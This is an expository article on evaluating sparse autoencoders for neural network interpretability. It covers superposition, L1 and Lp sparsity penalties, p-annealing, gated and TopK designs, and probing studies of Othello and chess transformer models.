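# Evaluating sparse dictionary learning on neural networks whose features are known

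## Sparse dictionaries and the problem of grading them

Sparse dictionary learning describes each data point as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, which an algorithm learns from the data. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks use it to break up a network's activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer computes. They hope that each entry will stand for one thing a person can name, such as French text or a knight on a particular square. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild an activation vector from a few active units.

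*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) credits Bruno Olshausen and David Field with bringing sparse coding into neuroscience in 1996, in work on natural images. In 2023 two groups, one led by Trenton Bricken and the other by Hoagy Cunningham, published sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the activations of language models, and many variants followed.

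An SAE's output is hard to check because nobody has a list of what a language model's activations contain. Researchers therefore either rely on indirect scores or test the method on cases where they know at least some of the features.

### Features as directions

The activations of a layer with *n* units, or neurons, form a point in *n*-dimensional space. Some neurons respond to only one thing, but according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, where many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

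A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Each feature has a direction in activation space, which need not line up with any neuron. If the features have values a₁, a₂, a₃, … and directions w₁, w₂, w₃, …, the activation vector is a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that real activations have roughly this form. In a famous example with word vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Only the step from features to activations has to be linear, so a feature can still be a very complicated function of the input.

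A space of *n* dimensions has room for at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition is the storing of more features than that, in directions that overlap. Three features in two dimensions are enough to see how it works, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use them as an example. Call the features A, B and C and space their directions 120° apart:

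A = (1, 0), B = (−½, √3/2), C = (−½, −√3/2)

We read a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. When A alone is on, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. The two negative readings are interference. A ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, corrects the readings to 1, 0 and 0.

When A and B are on together, the activation is (½, √3/2). After the ReLU the readings are ½, ½ and 0, which identify the right pair but at half strength. When all three features are on equally, their directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as when nothing is on, so no decoder can separate those two cases. The arrangement is useful only if the features are sparse, meaning that few are on at once.

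Interference can also be positive, and then a plain ReLU does not remove it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes five features arranged as a pentagon, with neighbours 72° apart. When two neighbours are both active, each reads as 1.31 instead of its true value of 1. Adding dimensions greatly reduces the crowding, because the number of directions whose pairwise overlap stays below a fixed tolerance grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, *n*.

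Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks can represent more features than they have dimensions. They trained very small networks to pass five artificial features of unequal importance through two dimensions. With dense features, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, as a pentagon. They say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Finding neurons that respond to several features does not show that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating two perpendicular features by 45° makes both neurons respond to both features, even though the features' directions stay perpendicular.

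Some features may not be single directions. The same survey describes work by Joshua Engels and colleagues, who found days of the week and months arranged in circles within two-dimensional subspaces. Researchers still dispute whether such a circle is one feature or several compressed ones.

The word "feature" has no agreed definition. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input, but this would include oddities such as "cat plus car". They also considered counting only properties people can understand, but this would exclude anything a network discovers before people do. They tentatively settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular. It is useful to call a unit that an SAE has learned a "latent" instead, because it may not match a feature.

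### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer vector z of latent activations, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b. Each column of W_dec is a unit vector in the original space, a candidate for some feature's direction, and the matching entry of z is the SAE's estimate of how strongly that feature is present. The output therefore has the form that the linear representation hypothesis assigns to the activation itself. The dictionary is usually several times wider than the layer. For example, Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents on layers of 512 dimensions.

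Training minimises a sum of two terms, commonly

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of z)

where λ is a number the researcher chooses. The first term is the reconstruction error, and it rewards a faithful copy. On its own it is useless as a guide to features. With 2*n* latents, an SAE could give one latent to the positive half of every axis and another to the negative half, and copy every input perfectly without separating any features.

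The second term, the L1 penalty, grows with the total activation of the latents. On its own it would set every latent to zero, and even combined with the first term it tends to push activations below their correct values, a fault known as shrinkage. Together the terms favor accurate reconstructions with little total activation. In the three-feature example, the activation (1, 0) could be A at strength 1, or A at 1½ with B and C at ½ each. Both reconstruct it exactly, but A alone has the lower penalty. The method assumes that if the network composed its activations from a few features at a time, the accurate reconstruction with the lowest penalty will use those same features.

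### The usual scores

Three scores for an SAE need no knowledge of the true features. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input, so lower means sparser. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction reproduces:

1 − (mean squared reconstruction error) / (total variance of the activations)

A perfect copy scores 1, and always answering with the average activation scores 0.

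Loss recovered looks at behaviour instead. The researcher runs the model with x̂ in place of x and measures its loss, the penalty for poor predictions of the next token. The score places that loss on a scale between two others:

(H_SAE − H_zero) / (H_original − H_zero)

H_original is the loss of the untouched model, and H_zero is the loss with the activation set to all zeros. If the loss were 2.4 with the SAE, 2.0 for the original model and 10.0 with zeros, loss recovered would be 0.95. Some researchers replace the activation with its average instead of zeros, and scores with different baselines are not comparable.

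Knowing which inputs have a property allows a stricter test of a latent as a detector of that property. Precision is the share of its firings that are correct. Recall is the share of true cases on which it fires. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is closer to the lower of the two. If 100 inputs have the property and a latent fires on 50 inputs, 40 of them correctly, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.4 and its F1 is 0.53. Accuracy can make a bad detector of a rare property look good. If 1% of inputs have the property, a latent that never fires is 99% accurate but has zero recall.

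### Why a good reconstruction can be wrong

Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting L0 against explained variance or loss recovered, and prefer those that reconstruct well with few active latents. The three-feature example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that, of 200 inputs, 60 contain only A, 60 contain only B, 40 contain both A and B, and 40 contain only C, always at strength 1. An SAE whose three latents point along the true directions can reconstruct all 200 activations exactly. Its L0 is 1.2, because the 40 inputs with both A and B need two latents each and the rest need one.

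A second SAE could add a fourth latent that points at (½, √3/2), where the activation lands when A and B are on together, and keep the latents for A and B off on those inputs. An ordinary ReLU encoder can do this if each latent's encoder weights are twice its direction and its bias is −1. Reconstruction is still perfect and L0 falls to 1.0, so this SAE does better than the first on the usual scores. But its latent for A misses 40 of the 100 inputs where A is present, so that latent's recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.75, while the first SAE's latents score 1 on both. Comparing directions would not expose this fault, because all three true directions are still in the dictionary, so an evaluation also has to check whether each latent fires when its feature is present.

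This case is constructed, but the pressure behind it is general. As Shi and colleagues note, giving a frequent combination its own latent is sparser than activating one latent for each part. They also distinguish working out feature values when the directions are known from finding the directions using activations alone. The second problem is harder because different sets of directions can explain the same data, and accurate reconstruction doesn't show which set is right. Mathematicians have proved that some methods find the right directions, but only under assumptions about the features that nobody has verified for a trained language model.

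An SAE can explain most of the variance in activations and still recover few of the true features. The survey reports an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who made artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with the same number of latents. In one setting the SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but only 7 to 9% of the true directions had a learned direction close to them (a cosine similarity above 0.8), and almost all of those belonged to the most frequent features. Similarly, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found in *SynthSAEBench* that the SAE design with the best explained variance was poor at recovering features.

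Another weakness of explained variance is that it weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, whether or not the network uses that variation. The survey also reports that Braun and colleagues (2024) found an SAE that had used 593 latents on a cluster around one high-variance direction. Replacing the activation's value along that direction barely changed the network's output, except at the first token. Loss recovered would be less misleading here, but it still could not show whether the latents in a behaviour-preserving reconstruction were the right ones.

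### Where researchers know the answer

Researchers can grade an SAE most completely on activations they have made themselves. A program fixes a list of directions, called the generating dictionary, decides for each sample which features fire and how strongly, and adds them up. Every true direction and firing is therefore known and can be compared with what the SAE learned. However, a real network's activations may not be built this way. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that nobody knows how many features to include, how strongly to correlate them, or how much they should overlap, and that there may be phenomena nobody has thought to include. They regard their benchmark as a lower bound, because an SAE that fails when the linear representation hypothesis holds by construction has little hope on a real model, though success is harder to interpret.

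Board games offer a trained network together with facts that code can check. A model trained to predict chess moves receives only the moves, but a program can replay them and determine with certainty whether a knight stands on f3 at any position. The network may not represent that fact, however, or may represent it in another form. Karvonen and colleagues found that interpretable latents usually tracked properties relative to the player about to move, such as "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned". Researchers also choose which facts to check, and their list leaves out whatever else the network has learned.

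A linear probe, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples to predict one named property from the activations, helps test whether the network represents that property. If the probe succeeds but no latent matches the property, the information was linearly readable and the SAE failed to isolate it. The probe's success does not prove that the network uses the property, since many functions of the input can be read this way even from networks with random weights.

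A probe can also fail to find a feature that the network represents. If two rarely active features lie at opposite ends of a single axis, a linear readout can never explain more than half the variance of either one, while a ReLU readout becomes nearly perfect as the features grow rarer. Shi and colleagues also work through this case, which is a reason to treat probes as a strong reference but not as the truth.

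For ordinary language, people have to supply the answer themselves. They may label texts, for instance as French or not French, and check whether any latent identifies the French ones. They may also supply directions, as Makelov and colleagues (2025) did for a task in which GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Earlier research had identified which attributes of the sentence matter. For each value of an attribute, Makelov and colleagues subtracted the average activation over all sentences from the average over sentences with that value. The resulting directions formed a reference dictionary to compare with an SAE's.

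They could test this reference by its effects on the model, which would not be possible with a label alone. Reconstructing activations from the reference should preserve the model's task performance, removing its component from the activations should destroy that performance, and changing a couple of entries should have the same effect as swapping in the activation from a different sentence. The reference passed all three tests. However, it covers only the attributes that people chose to include, on one narrow task. Because it is made of averages, it can also miss a property that changes the spread of the activations but not their mean.

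## How sparsity is enforced, from the L1 penalty to p-annealing

The L1 penalty limits the total activation of an SAE's latents, but researchers want to limit the number of active latents. The two usually rise and fall together. When they don't, the penalty causes shrinkage and can favour a code that uses more latents than necessary. Several groups have tried to fix this by changing the penalty or the encoder.

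### Why L1 stands in for L0

The Lp penalty is the sum of f^p over all latents, where f is a latent's activation (zero or positive) and p is between 0 and 1. At p = 1, it equals the L1 penalty. As p approaches 0, it approaches L0, because any positive number raised to the power 0 is 1.

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, adjusts each weight according to how the loss responds to a tiny change in it. This doesn't work for L0, the number of active latents, because a tiny change usually leaves the count the same. If a latent's activation moves from 0.50 to 0.49, L0 doesn't change, and it drops by one only when the activation reaches zero. Trying every combination is also impractical, since even with a fixed dictionary of 4,096 latents, there are more than 10^53 ways to choose 20 of them. As Karvonen and colleagues note, minimising L0 is NP-hard in general, meaning that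 nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in a reasonable time.

L1 is easier to minimise because it is convex, so moving downhill from any point leads to its lowest value. For activations between 0 and 1, it is also the largest convex function that never exceeds the number of nonzero activations. L1 can push a weak activation to exactly zero because the slope of λf is λ however small f is. A penalty on f² would not do this, because its slope approaches zero as f does.

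Total activation can fall without any gain in sparsity, though. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) describes how halving the encoder's output and doubling the decoder's columns leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the L1 penalty. This can be prevented by resetting every decoder column to length 1 after each training step, or by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder column. Lowering p reduces the benefit of this rescaling but doesn't eliminate it. Halving every activation cuts the penalty by 50% at p = 1 but by only 13% at p = 0.2.

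Even with columns of length 1, L1 and L0 can rank two codes differently. Suppose an SAE can reconstruct an activation vector with either two latents at 0.9 each or three at 0.5 each. The L1 penalty is 1.8 for the first code and 1.5 for the second, so L1 favours the code with more latents. At p = 0.2 the penalties are 1.96 and 2.61, so the order reverses.

### Shrinkage

One latent is enough to show why L1 makes activations too small. Suppose the true activation is a, and the SAE is free to choose f so as to minimise

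(a − f)² + λf

Setting the derivative, −2(a − f) + λ, to zero gives f = a − λ/2. (If a is below λ/2, the best f is 0.) With a = 1 and λ = 0.4, f is 0.8, which is 20% too low. Reconstruction would be perfect at f = 1, but lowering f slightly from there adds almost no squared error and reduces the penalty by λ per unit of activation. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the same effect with λ = 1, which halves the activation.

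L1 subtracts the same amount from strong and weak activations. With λ = 0.4, an activation of 5 becomes 4.8 and one of 0.3 becomes 0.1, so multiplying both by the same constant afterwards cannot correct them. A single constant can still summarize the shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues define the relative reconstruction bias, γ, as the divisor that brings an SAE's reconstructions as close as possible to the real activations. A value below 1 indicates shrinkage, and γ is 0.8 in the one-latent example.

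Shrinkage also depends on the form of the error term. Karvonen and colleagues use the distance ‖x − x̂‖ in their baseline loss, while most others use its square. With the unsquared distance and λ below 1, a single latent does not shrink if it can reconstruct its input perfectly, but it does if some error remains that it cannot remove. For example, with a = 1, λ = 0.4 and a leftover error of 0.5 in another direction, the best f is 0.78.

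In 2024, Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey drew attention to shrinkage in SAEs and proposed training a finished SAE further without the sparsity penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues argued that retraining all of the weights this way either loses sparsity or makes the directions harder to interpret. To test how much correcting the magnitudes alone helps, they froze an SAE trained with L1 on a one-layer language model and learned only a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap between the frozen SAE and their proposed design. The L1 penalty had apparently led to worse directions as well as smaller activations.

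### Penalties with p below 1

Replace λf with λf^p in the one-latent problem. The derivative is zero when

2(a − f) = λ · p · f^(p−1)

For a = 1 and λ = 0.4, the solution is f ≈ 0.89 at p = 0.5, where both sides are about 0.21, and f ≈ 0.96 at p = 0.2, where both are about 0.08. Shrinkage falls from 20% at p = 1 to 11% and then 4%. When p is small, f^p is nearly flat around f = 1, so lowering a strong activation barely reduces the penalty.

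Weak activations fare differently. The table shows the best choice of f for λ = 0.4 under each penalty.

| Penalty | Best f when a = 1 | Value of a below which f = 0 is best | Smallest non-zero f |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | none (f can be arbitrarily small) |
| Lp, p = 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Lp, p = 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| L0 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

*Does ℓp-minimization outperform ℓ1-minimization?* (Zheng, Maleki and colleagues, 2015) gives general formulas for the last two columns. L1 keeps every activation above a low threshold and reduces each by the same amount, while L0 has a high threshold and leaves the activations above it unchanged. As p falls, the best choice moves from L1's behaviour towards L0's.

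However, a penalty with p below 1 makes the best f harder to find, because its slope, λ · p · f^(p−1), grows without limit as f approaches zero. As a result, f = 0 is always a local optimum, where any small step raises the loss, however large a is. With a = 1 and p = 0.5, the loss rises from 1.00 at f = 0 to 1.02 at about f = 0.01, then falls to 0.39 at f = 0.89. With p = 0.2 it peaks higher, at 1.14. Under L1, the loss falls steadily from 1.00 at f = 0 to 0.36 at f = 0.8.

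This matters most early in training, when a latent's direction is still poor and it responds only weakly to the inputs it might later detect. A low-p penalty can switch the latent off before its direction improves. Karvonen and colleagues saw training get stuck in local optima in their first experiments with low p.

Two other groups had already tried penalties that flatten out for strong activations. Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann took a square root in the L1 penalty. If the root applies to each activation, this is the p = 0.5 case with p held fixed. Adam Jermyn and colleagues used tanh(f), which rises like f near zero and levels off at 1. In the one-latent example with λ = 0.4, the tanh penalty gives f ≈ 0.90, about as good as p = 0.5. Its slope at zero is finite, so it does not create the same trap, but it treats very weak activations much as L1 does.

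### The p-annealing schedule

Karvonen and colleagues begin with L1, which is easier to train, and lower p gradually. At training step s the penalty is

λ_s · (sum of f^(p_s) over all latents)

p stays at 1 until step 10,000 and then falls linearly to 0.2 at the last step. Each SAE trains on 300 million tokens in batches of 8,192, or about 36,600 steps, so p is about 0.7 at step 20,000 and 0.4 at step 30,000. The hope is that most latents will have roughly the right directions and respond strongly to the right inputs before the traps near zero become serious.

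Changing p also changes the size of the penalty, so λ has to change with it. When Karvonen and colleagues held λ constant, the penalty was far too weak in the early phase, and the results were worse than with a constant p from the start. Their solution, coefficient annealing, stores the latent activations from the most recent batches in a queue. Before each reduction in p, it computes the penalty sum on those stored activations with the old p and with the new one:

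new λ = old λ × (sum of f^(old p)) / (sum of f^(new p))

If a queue holds just three activations, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01, and p jumps from 1 to 0.5, the sum of the activations raised to the power p rises from 0.30 to 0.80, because their square roots are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Multiplying λ by the ratio of the old sum to the new one, 0.375, lowers it from 0.4 to 0.15 and keeps the total penalty at 0.12. In a real run p falls by only about 0.00003 per step, and on these activations a single update would lower λ by about 0.005%. With activations above 1, λ has to rise instead. For 4 and 9, the same jump in p lowers the sum from 13 to 5.

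The total penalty stays the same, but it now pushes some activations towards zero harder than others. The slope of the penalty was 0.4 for all three activations before the change, and afterwards it is 0.15 for the activation of 0.25, about 0.38 for 0.04 and 0.75 for 0.01. The strongest activation can now grow back towards its correct value, while the weakest is pushed towards zero almost twice as hard as before. Coefficient annealing uses recent batches to keep the total steady from one step to the next, but the total can still drift over a whole run because the activations change as the SAE learns.

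Only the training loss changes, so the trained model is an ordinary ReLU SAE, as Brzozowski and Chung point out. This keeps it simple to use but limits what the encoder can do. According to the table, the best response to an Lp penalty jumps from zero straight to a sizeable value. A ReLU's output rises continuously from zero, so it can only approximate a jump with a steep slope. For example, an encoder with doubled weights and a bias of −1 outputs zero for a lone feature below strength 0.5 and correctly outputs 1 for strength 1, but it outputs 0.5 for strength 0.75 and 3 for strength 2. When features vary in strength, a ReLU encoder has to trade a clean cutoff against accurate magnitudes, whatever penalty it was trained with.

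### What the theory of compressed sensing promises

Karvonen and colleagues based p-annealing on a technique from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a sparse signal from few measurements. The signal is an unknown vector x with N entries, most of them zero. The measurements are y = Ax + w, where A is a known matrix with fewer rows than columns and w is noise. Reading a network's activations is a similar problem, where y is the activation vector, A is the dictionary and x is the vector of latent activations.

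p-continuation first solves the problem with an L1 penalty, then uses the solution as the starting point for a slightly smaller p, and repeats until it reaches the target p. Each problem differs only a little from the one before, so its best solution should be close to the starting point. p-annealing follows the same reasoning but doesn't wait for training to converge before lowering p again. It also carries over the weights of a network that handles every input, whereas p-continuation carries over the solution for one signal.

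Zheng and colleagues found that, without noise and in the limit of very large problems, the best solution for any p below 1 recovers x exactly once the number of measurements exceeds the number of non-zero entries in x. L1 needs considerably more measurements. Among values of p below 1, smaller ones have an advantage only when there is a little noise. With a lot of noise, L1 beats every p below 1.

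These results concern the best solution, which an algorithm still has to find. When the algorithm started from a bad point, on the signals least suited to the method, low values of p did much worse than L1, and only values above about 0.9 did slightly better. p-continuation in effect finds the best p automatically, so it too improves only slightly on L1 in that worst case. It can help far more when noise is low and on other signals, such as those whose non-zero entries follow a normal distribution. Part of the analysis uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is widely accepted but not fully rigorous.

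Smaller p is not always better, even without noise. Wang, Xu and Tang (2010), in *On the Performance of Sparse Recovery via L_p-minimization*, found that smaller p is better when a method has to recover every vector with up to a certain number of non-zero entries. But if the positions and signs of those entries are fixed in advance, L1 can succeed when more than two-thirds of the entries are non-zero, while no p below 1 can. SAE codes are far sparser than that, so this exception may matter little in practice here.

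A larger difficulty is that all of these results take A as known, and the analysis by Zheng and colleagues also assumes that its entries are random. An SAE has to learn its dictionary along with the latent activations, and this joint problem is not convex even at p = 1. The opening L1 phase of p-annealing is therefore easier to optimise than the later phases, but it isn't guaranteed to reach the best solution. An SAE also computes its latent activations in a single pass through the encoder, while compressed sensing algorithms run many iterations on each signal. If the dictionary is too small for all of the network's features, the missing ones act somewhat like noise, and noise favours L1.

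A penalty closer to L0 does not ensure the right dictionary either. In the earlier example with 200 inputs, an SAE with an extra latent for "A and B together" was sparser than the correct one. Every active latent in that example has an activation of 1, and 1 to any power is 1, so the wrong SAE's penalty is lower by the same amount under L1, L0 and every p in between, and lowering p does not correct the error.

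### Separating selection from magnitude

Rajamanoharan and colleagues kept the L1 penalty and restricted what it can affect. A ReLU encoder does two jobs at once: it decides which latents are active and estimates how strongly. The first needs a sparsity penalty, and the second suffers from one. Their Gated SAE gives each job its own path:

π = W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate

m = ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag)

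A latent's activation is its entry of m if its entry of π is positive, and zero otherwise. Each row of W_mag is the matching row of W_gate multiplied by a learned positive number, so the design adds only two parameters per latent instead of doubling the size of the encoder.

Training the gate takes some care. Its output is either on or off, so a tiny change in W_gate normally changes nothing, and the reconstruction error gives it no gradient. The loss therefore has three terms:

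‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the positive entries of π) + ‖x − x̂_gate‖²

The first term trains the magnitudes and the decoder. The second applies the L1 penalty only to the gate. The third uses a second reconstruction, x̂_gate, which the decoder produces from the positive entries of π instead of the real activations. Without this term, the gate could minimize the penalty by turning every latent off. The decoder is frozen for this reconstruction, so the shrunken values in π cannot distort the dictionary. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues unfroze it, performance fell. Giving the two paths entirely separate weights made results slightly worse.

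Running the decoder twice adds 50% to the computation in each training step. The finished SAE doesn't need the second reconstruction, although Karvonen and colleagues apply the 50% figure to its use as well. Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced the shared weights partly to limit the computation needed after training.

With shared weights, a Gated SAE is equivalent to a single encoder with a different activation function, the JumpReLU, which outputs zero if its input is below a threshold θ and otherwise returns the input unchanged. With θ = 0.5, an input of 0.4 gives 0 and an input of 0.6 gives 0.6. A ReLU that first subtracts 0.5 has the same cutoff but turns 0.6 into 0.1. JumpReLU SAEs, which Rajamanoharan and other colleagues introduced later in 2024, use this function directly and learn a threshold for each latent. They have no separate gate, but the jump at θ causes the same gradient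 problem, so training the thresholds requires an approximation to the gradient.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that the networks under study contain no such jumps, and that their more flexible encoder might reconstruct activations in ways that have little to do with how the network works. They saw no sign of this on new data, but they had not tested whether the latents play a causal role in the network. They also concede that deleting the many very weak activations of an ordinary SAE, which raise its L0 and add little to the reconstruction, might remove part of their design's advantage. p-annealing puts its strongest pressure on those same weak activations during training.

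### Fixing the number of active latents

TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty. The encoder computes a value for every latent, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The researcher chooses the sparsity directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it, and nothing in the loss favours smaller activations. But every input gets k latents, however many features it contains.

BatchTopK relaxes TopK's limit by applying it to a whole batch instead of to each input. Suppose k = 2 and a batch has two inputs, one with latent values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the other with 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. TopK keeps 0.9 and 0.8 for the first input and 0.6 and 0.2 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values overall, which gives the first input three latents and the second input one, still an average of two per input.

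Matching Pursuit SAEs also use a fixed number of selections but make them one at a time. In each round, the SAE finds the latent whose direction best matches what remains of the activation, then subtracts that latent's contribution. An ordinary encoder scores all latents at once, so it cannot account for what other latents have already explained. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that the design has no separate encoder weights because it uses the decoder's directions for matching.

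Matryoshka SAEs put their latents in a fixed order and are trained on the summed losses of several nested SAEs, each using a longer run of latents from the start of that order. If the nested sizes are 500, 1,000 and 4,000, the first 500 latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, as must the first 1,000 and the full 4,000. Each nested SAE can use an L1 penalty, TopK or BatchTopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso explain that this nesting encourages the early latents to represent general concepts.

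This could help, for example, if a network has a feature for dogs and a more specific one for golden retrievers. An ordinary SAE can activate one fewer latent on golden retrievers by letting the "golden retriever" latent represent both features and leaving the "dog" latent off. If only the "dog" latent belongs to the first group, that group has to represent golden retrievers without the specific latent, which encourages the "dog" latent to stay on for every dog. Lowering p doesn't encourage this, because it strengthens the incentive to use fewer latents.

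### Combining p-annealing with the gated architecture

Because p-annealing changes only the penalty, it has no use in a TopK SAE, which has none. It does fit a Gated SAE. Karvonen and colleagues took the three-term loss and replaced the L1 penalty on the gate with

λ_s · (sum of the positive entries of π, each raised to the power p_s)

They left the two reconstruction terms as they were and called the result a Gated-Annealed SAE.

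The main reason to lower p here is that L1 measures total activation rather than the number of open gates. Shrinkage is now a lesser reason, since the penalty doesn't act on the magnitudes that form the final reconstruction. Whether a gate opens depends only on the sign of its entry in π, but L1 penalizes a gate value of 0.9 more than one of 0.5. Three gates at 0.5 therefore incur a smaller penalty than two at 0.9. With a low p, the penalty depends mostly on how many gates are open.

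The third term also conflicts less with a low p than with L1. It is small only when the gate values are large enough to reconstruct the activation. L1 pushes strong and weak gate values down alike, while a low p barely affects the strong ones. Karvonen and colleagues found that the best λ for the annealed version differs from the best λ for the ordinary Gated SAE, so a fair comparison has to try a range of λ values for each.

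## Othello and chess models, and the first attempts to read them with sparse autoencoders

Karvonen and colleagues tested their SAEs on two small networks that other researchers had already studied, one trained on Othello and one on chess. Both are transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with 8 layers and 512-dimensional activations. Each takes a game as a list of moves and outputs probabilities for what comes next. Neither receives the rules or any description of the board.

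### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so knowing who played on which square is not enough to work out the position.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games in which a program picked legal moves at random. Each token stands for the square where a player put a disc. Random games contain no strategy, so the model can learn only which moves are legal. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. A version trained without one of the four opening moves did almost as well (0.02%) on games it had never seen, so memorising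 whole games cannot explain the result.

However, Othello-GPT looks better when judged only by its top prediction. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves grows during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

Li and colleagues also trained a version on about 140,000 championship games, and its top prediction was an illegal move 5% of the time. According to Cao and colleagues, Keyon Vafa and others later found that this version can accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. Karvonen and colleagues used the version trained on random games, which did not have this fault.

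### How probes found the board

Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT tracks the board position by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, not much better than their error rate of about 27% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7% on the trained model, but only to about 26% on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

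Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that linear probes had done poorly because of how the discs were labelled. They relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes on the same model reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, but never exceeded 75% with the old ones. Nonlinear probes with the old labels reached 98.7%.

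The gap can be explained with algebra. For an occupied square, let s be +1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when s and t are equal and white when they differ, so its colour depends on the product s × t. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, a × s + b × t. Its two values for black discs, a + b and −a − b, add up to zero, as do its values for white discs, a − b and −a + b, so no cutoff can separate the black cases from the white ones. The probe could still recognise empty squares. If it identified all of them and guessed the colour of every disc, it would be right about 53% + 47%/2 = 76.5% of the time, close to the observed 75%.

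Both groups also tested whether the model uses the information. They altered its activations so that the probe's output changed for one square, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Without the alteration, the predictions contained 2.7 errors on average. Li and colleagues' method, which adjusts the activations step by step, cut this to 0.12. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations and got 0.10. Adding the direction for "empty" to erase a disc reduced the errors to 0.02.

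Some properties of the board are easier for the model to compute than others. A square outside the centre is empty unless its token has already appeared, and Nanda and colleagues could read emptiness with 98.9% accuracy partway through the first layer. Ownership takes more layers to compute because discs change colour. The researchers also found linear directions for which discs the latest move had flipped, so the model represents more than the contents of the squares. Late in the game, the model often computed the correct legal moves before the layer where a probe could read the whole board correctly. The researchers suspected that simpler rules are enough when few squares remain empty.

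Other researchers have found similar results in different networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) reports that linear probes work even on an Othello-GPT with a single layer. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the work to seven kinds of language model, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and reports up to 99% accuracy in matching board positions, without labelled training, to what the models had learned.

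### The chess model

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained the chess model on 16 million human games from Lichess. The model has the same architecture as Othello-GPT but reads the written record of a game one character at a time, so the move "Nf3" takes three tokens. Karvonen reports that 99.6% of the 8-layer model's moves are legal, compared with 99.8% for a 16-layer version. Karvonen and colleagues give 99.8% for the 8-layer model, which it also reached in a separate test on 5,000 positions.

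A chess square can be empty or hold any of 12 kinds of piece. Following Nanda and colleagues, Karvonen trained one set of linear probes for white's turns and another for black's. The best, at layer 6, classified 99.1% of squares correctly, compared with 75% on a network with random weights. He then took a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations. Before this edit, only 41% of its moves were legal on a board without the piece, because the model usually moved that piece. The edit raised the share to 90%, but it also made the probes' readings of some other pieces less distinct.

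Because the games came from real players, the model could learn more than the rules. Probes distinguished weak players from strong ones with 89% accuracy, compared with 70% on a random network. An SAE trained on this model may therefore have latents that represent the players as well as the pieces.

### The first sparse autoencoders on Othello-GPT

Since probes had shown that Othello-GPT represents the board, researchers could test whether SAEs would find this representation without labels. Girit and Rezaei (2023) made an early attempt in *Studying the benefits and limitations of sparse auto-encoders for compositional reasoning tasks*. They trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on five layers of Li and colleagues' Othello-GPT and compared them with SAEs of the same width on Pythia-70m, a small language model. With 8,192 latents, the mean squared error was five to seven times higher on Othello-GPT.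 They took this as a sign that SAEs work less well on networks that build up a result over several layers.

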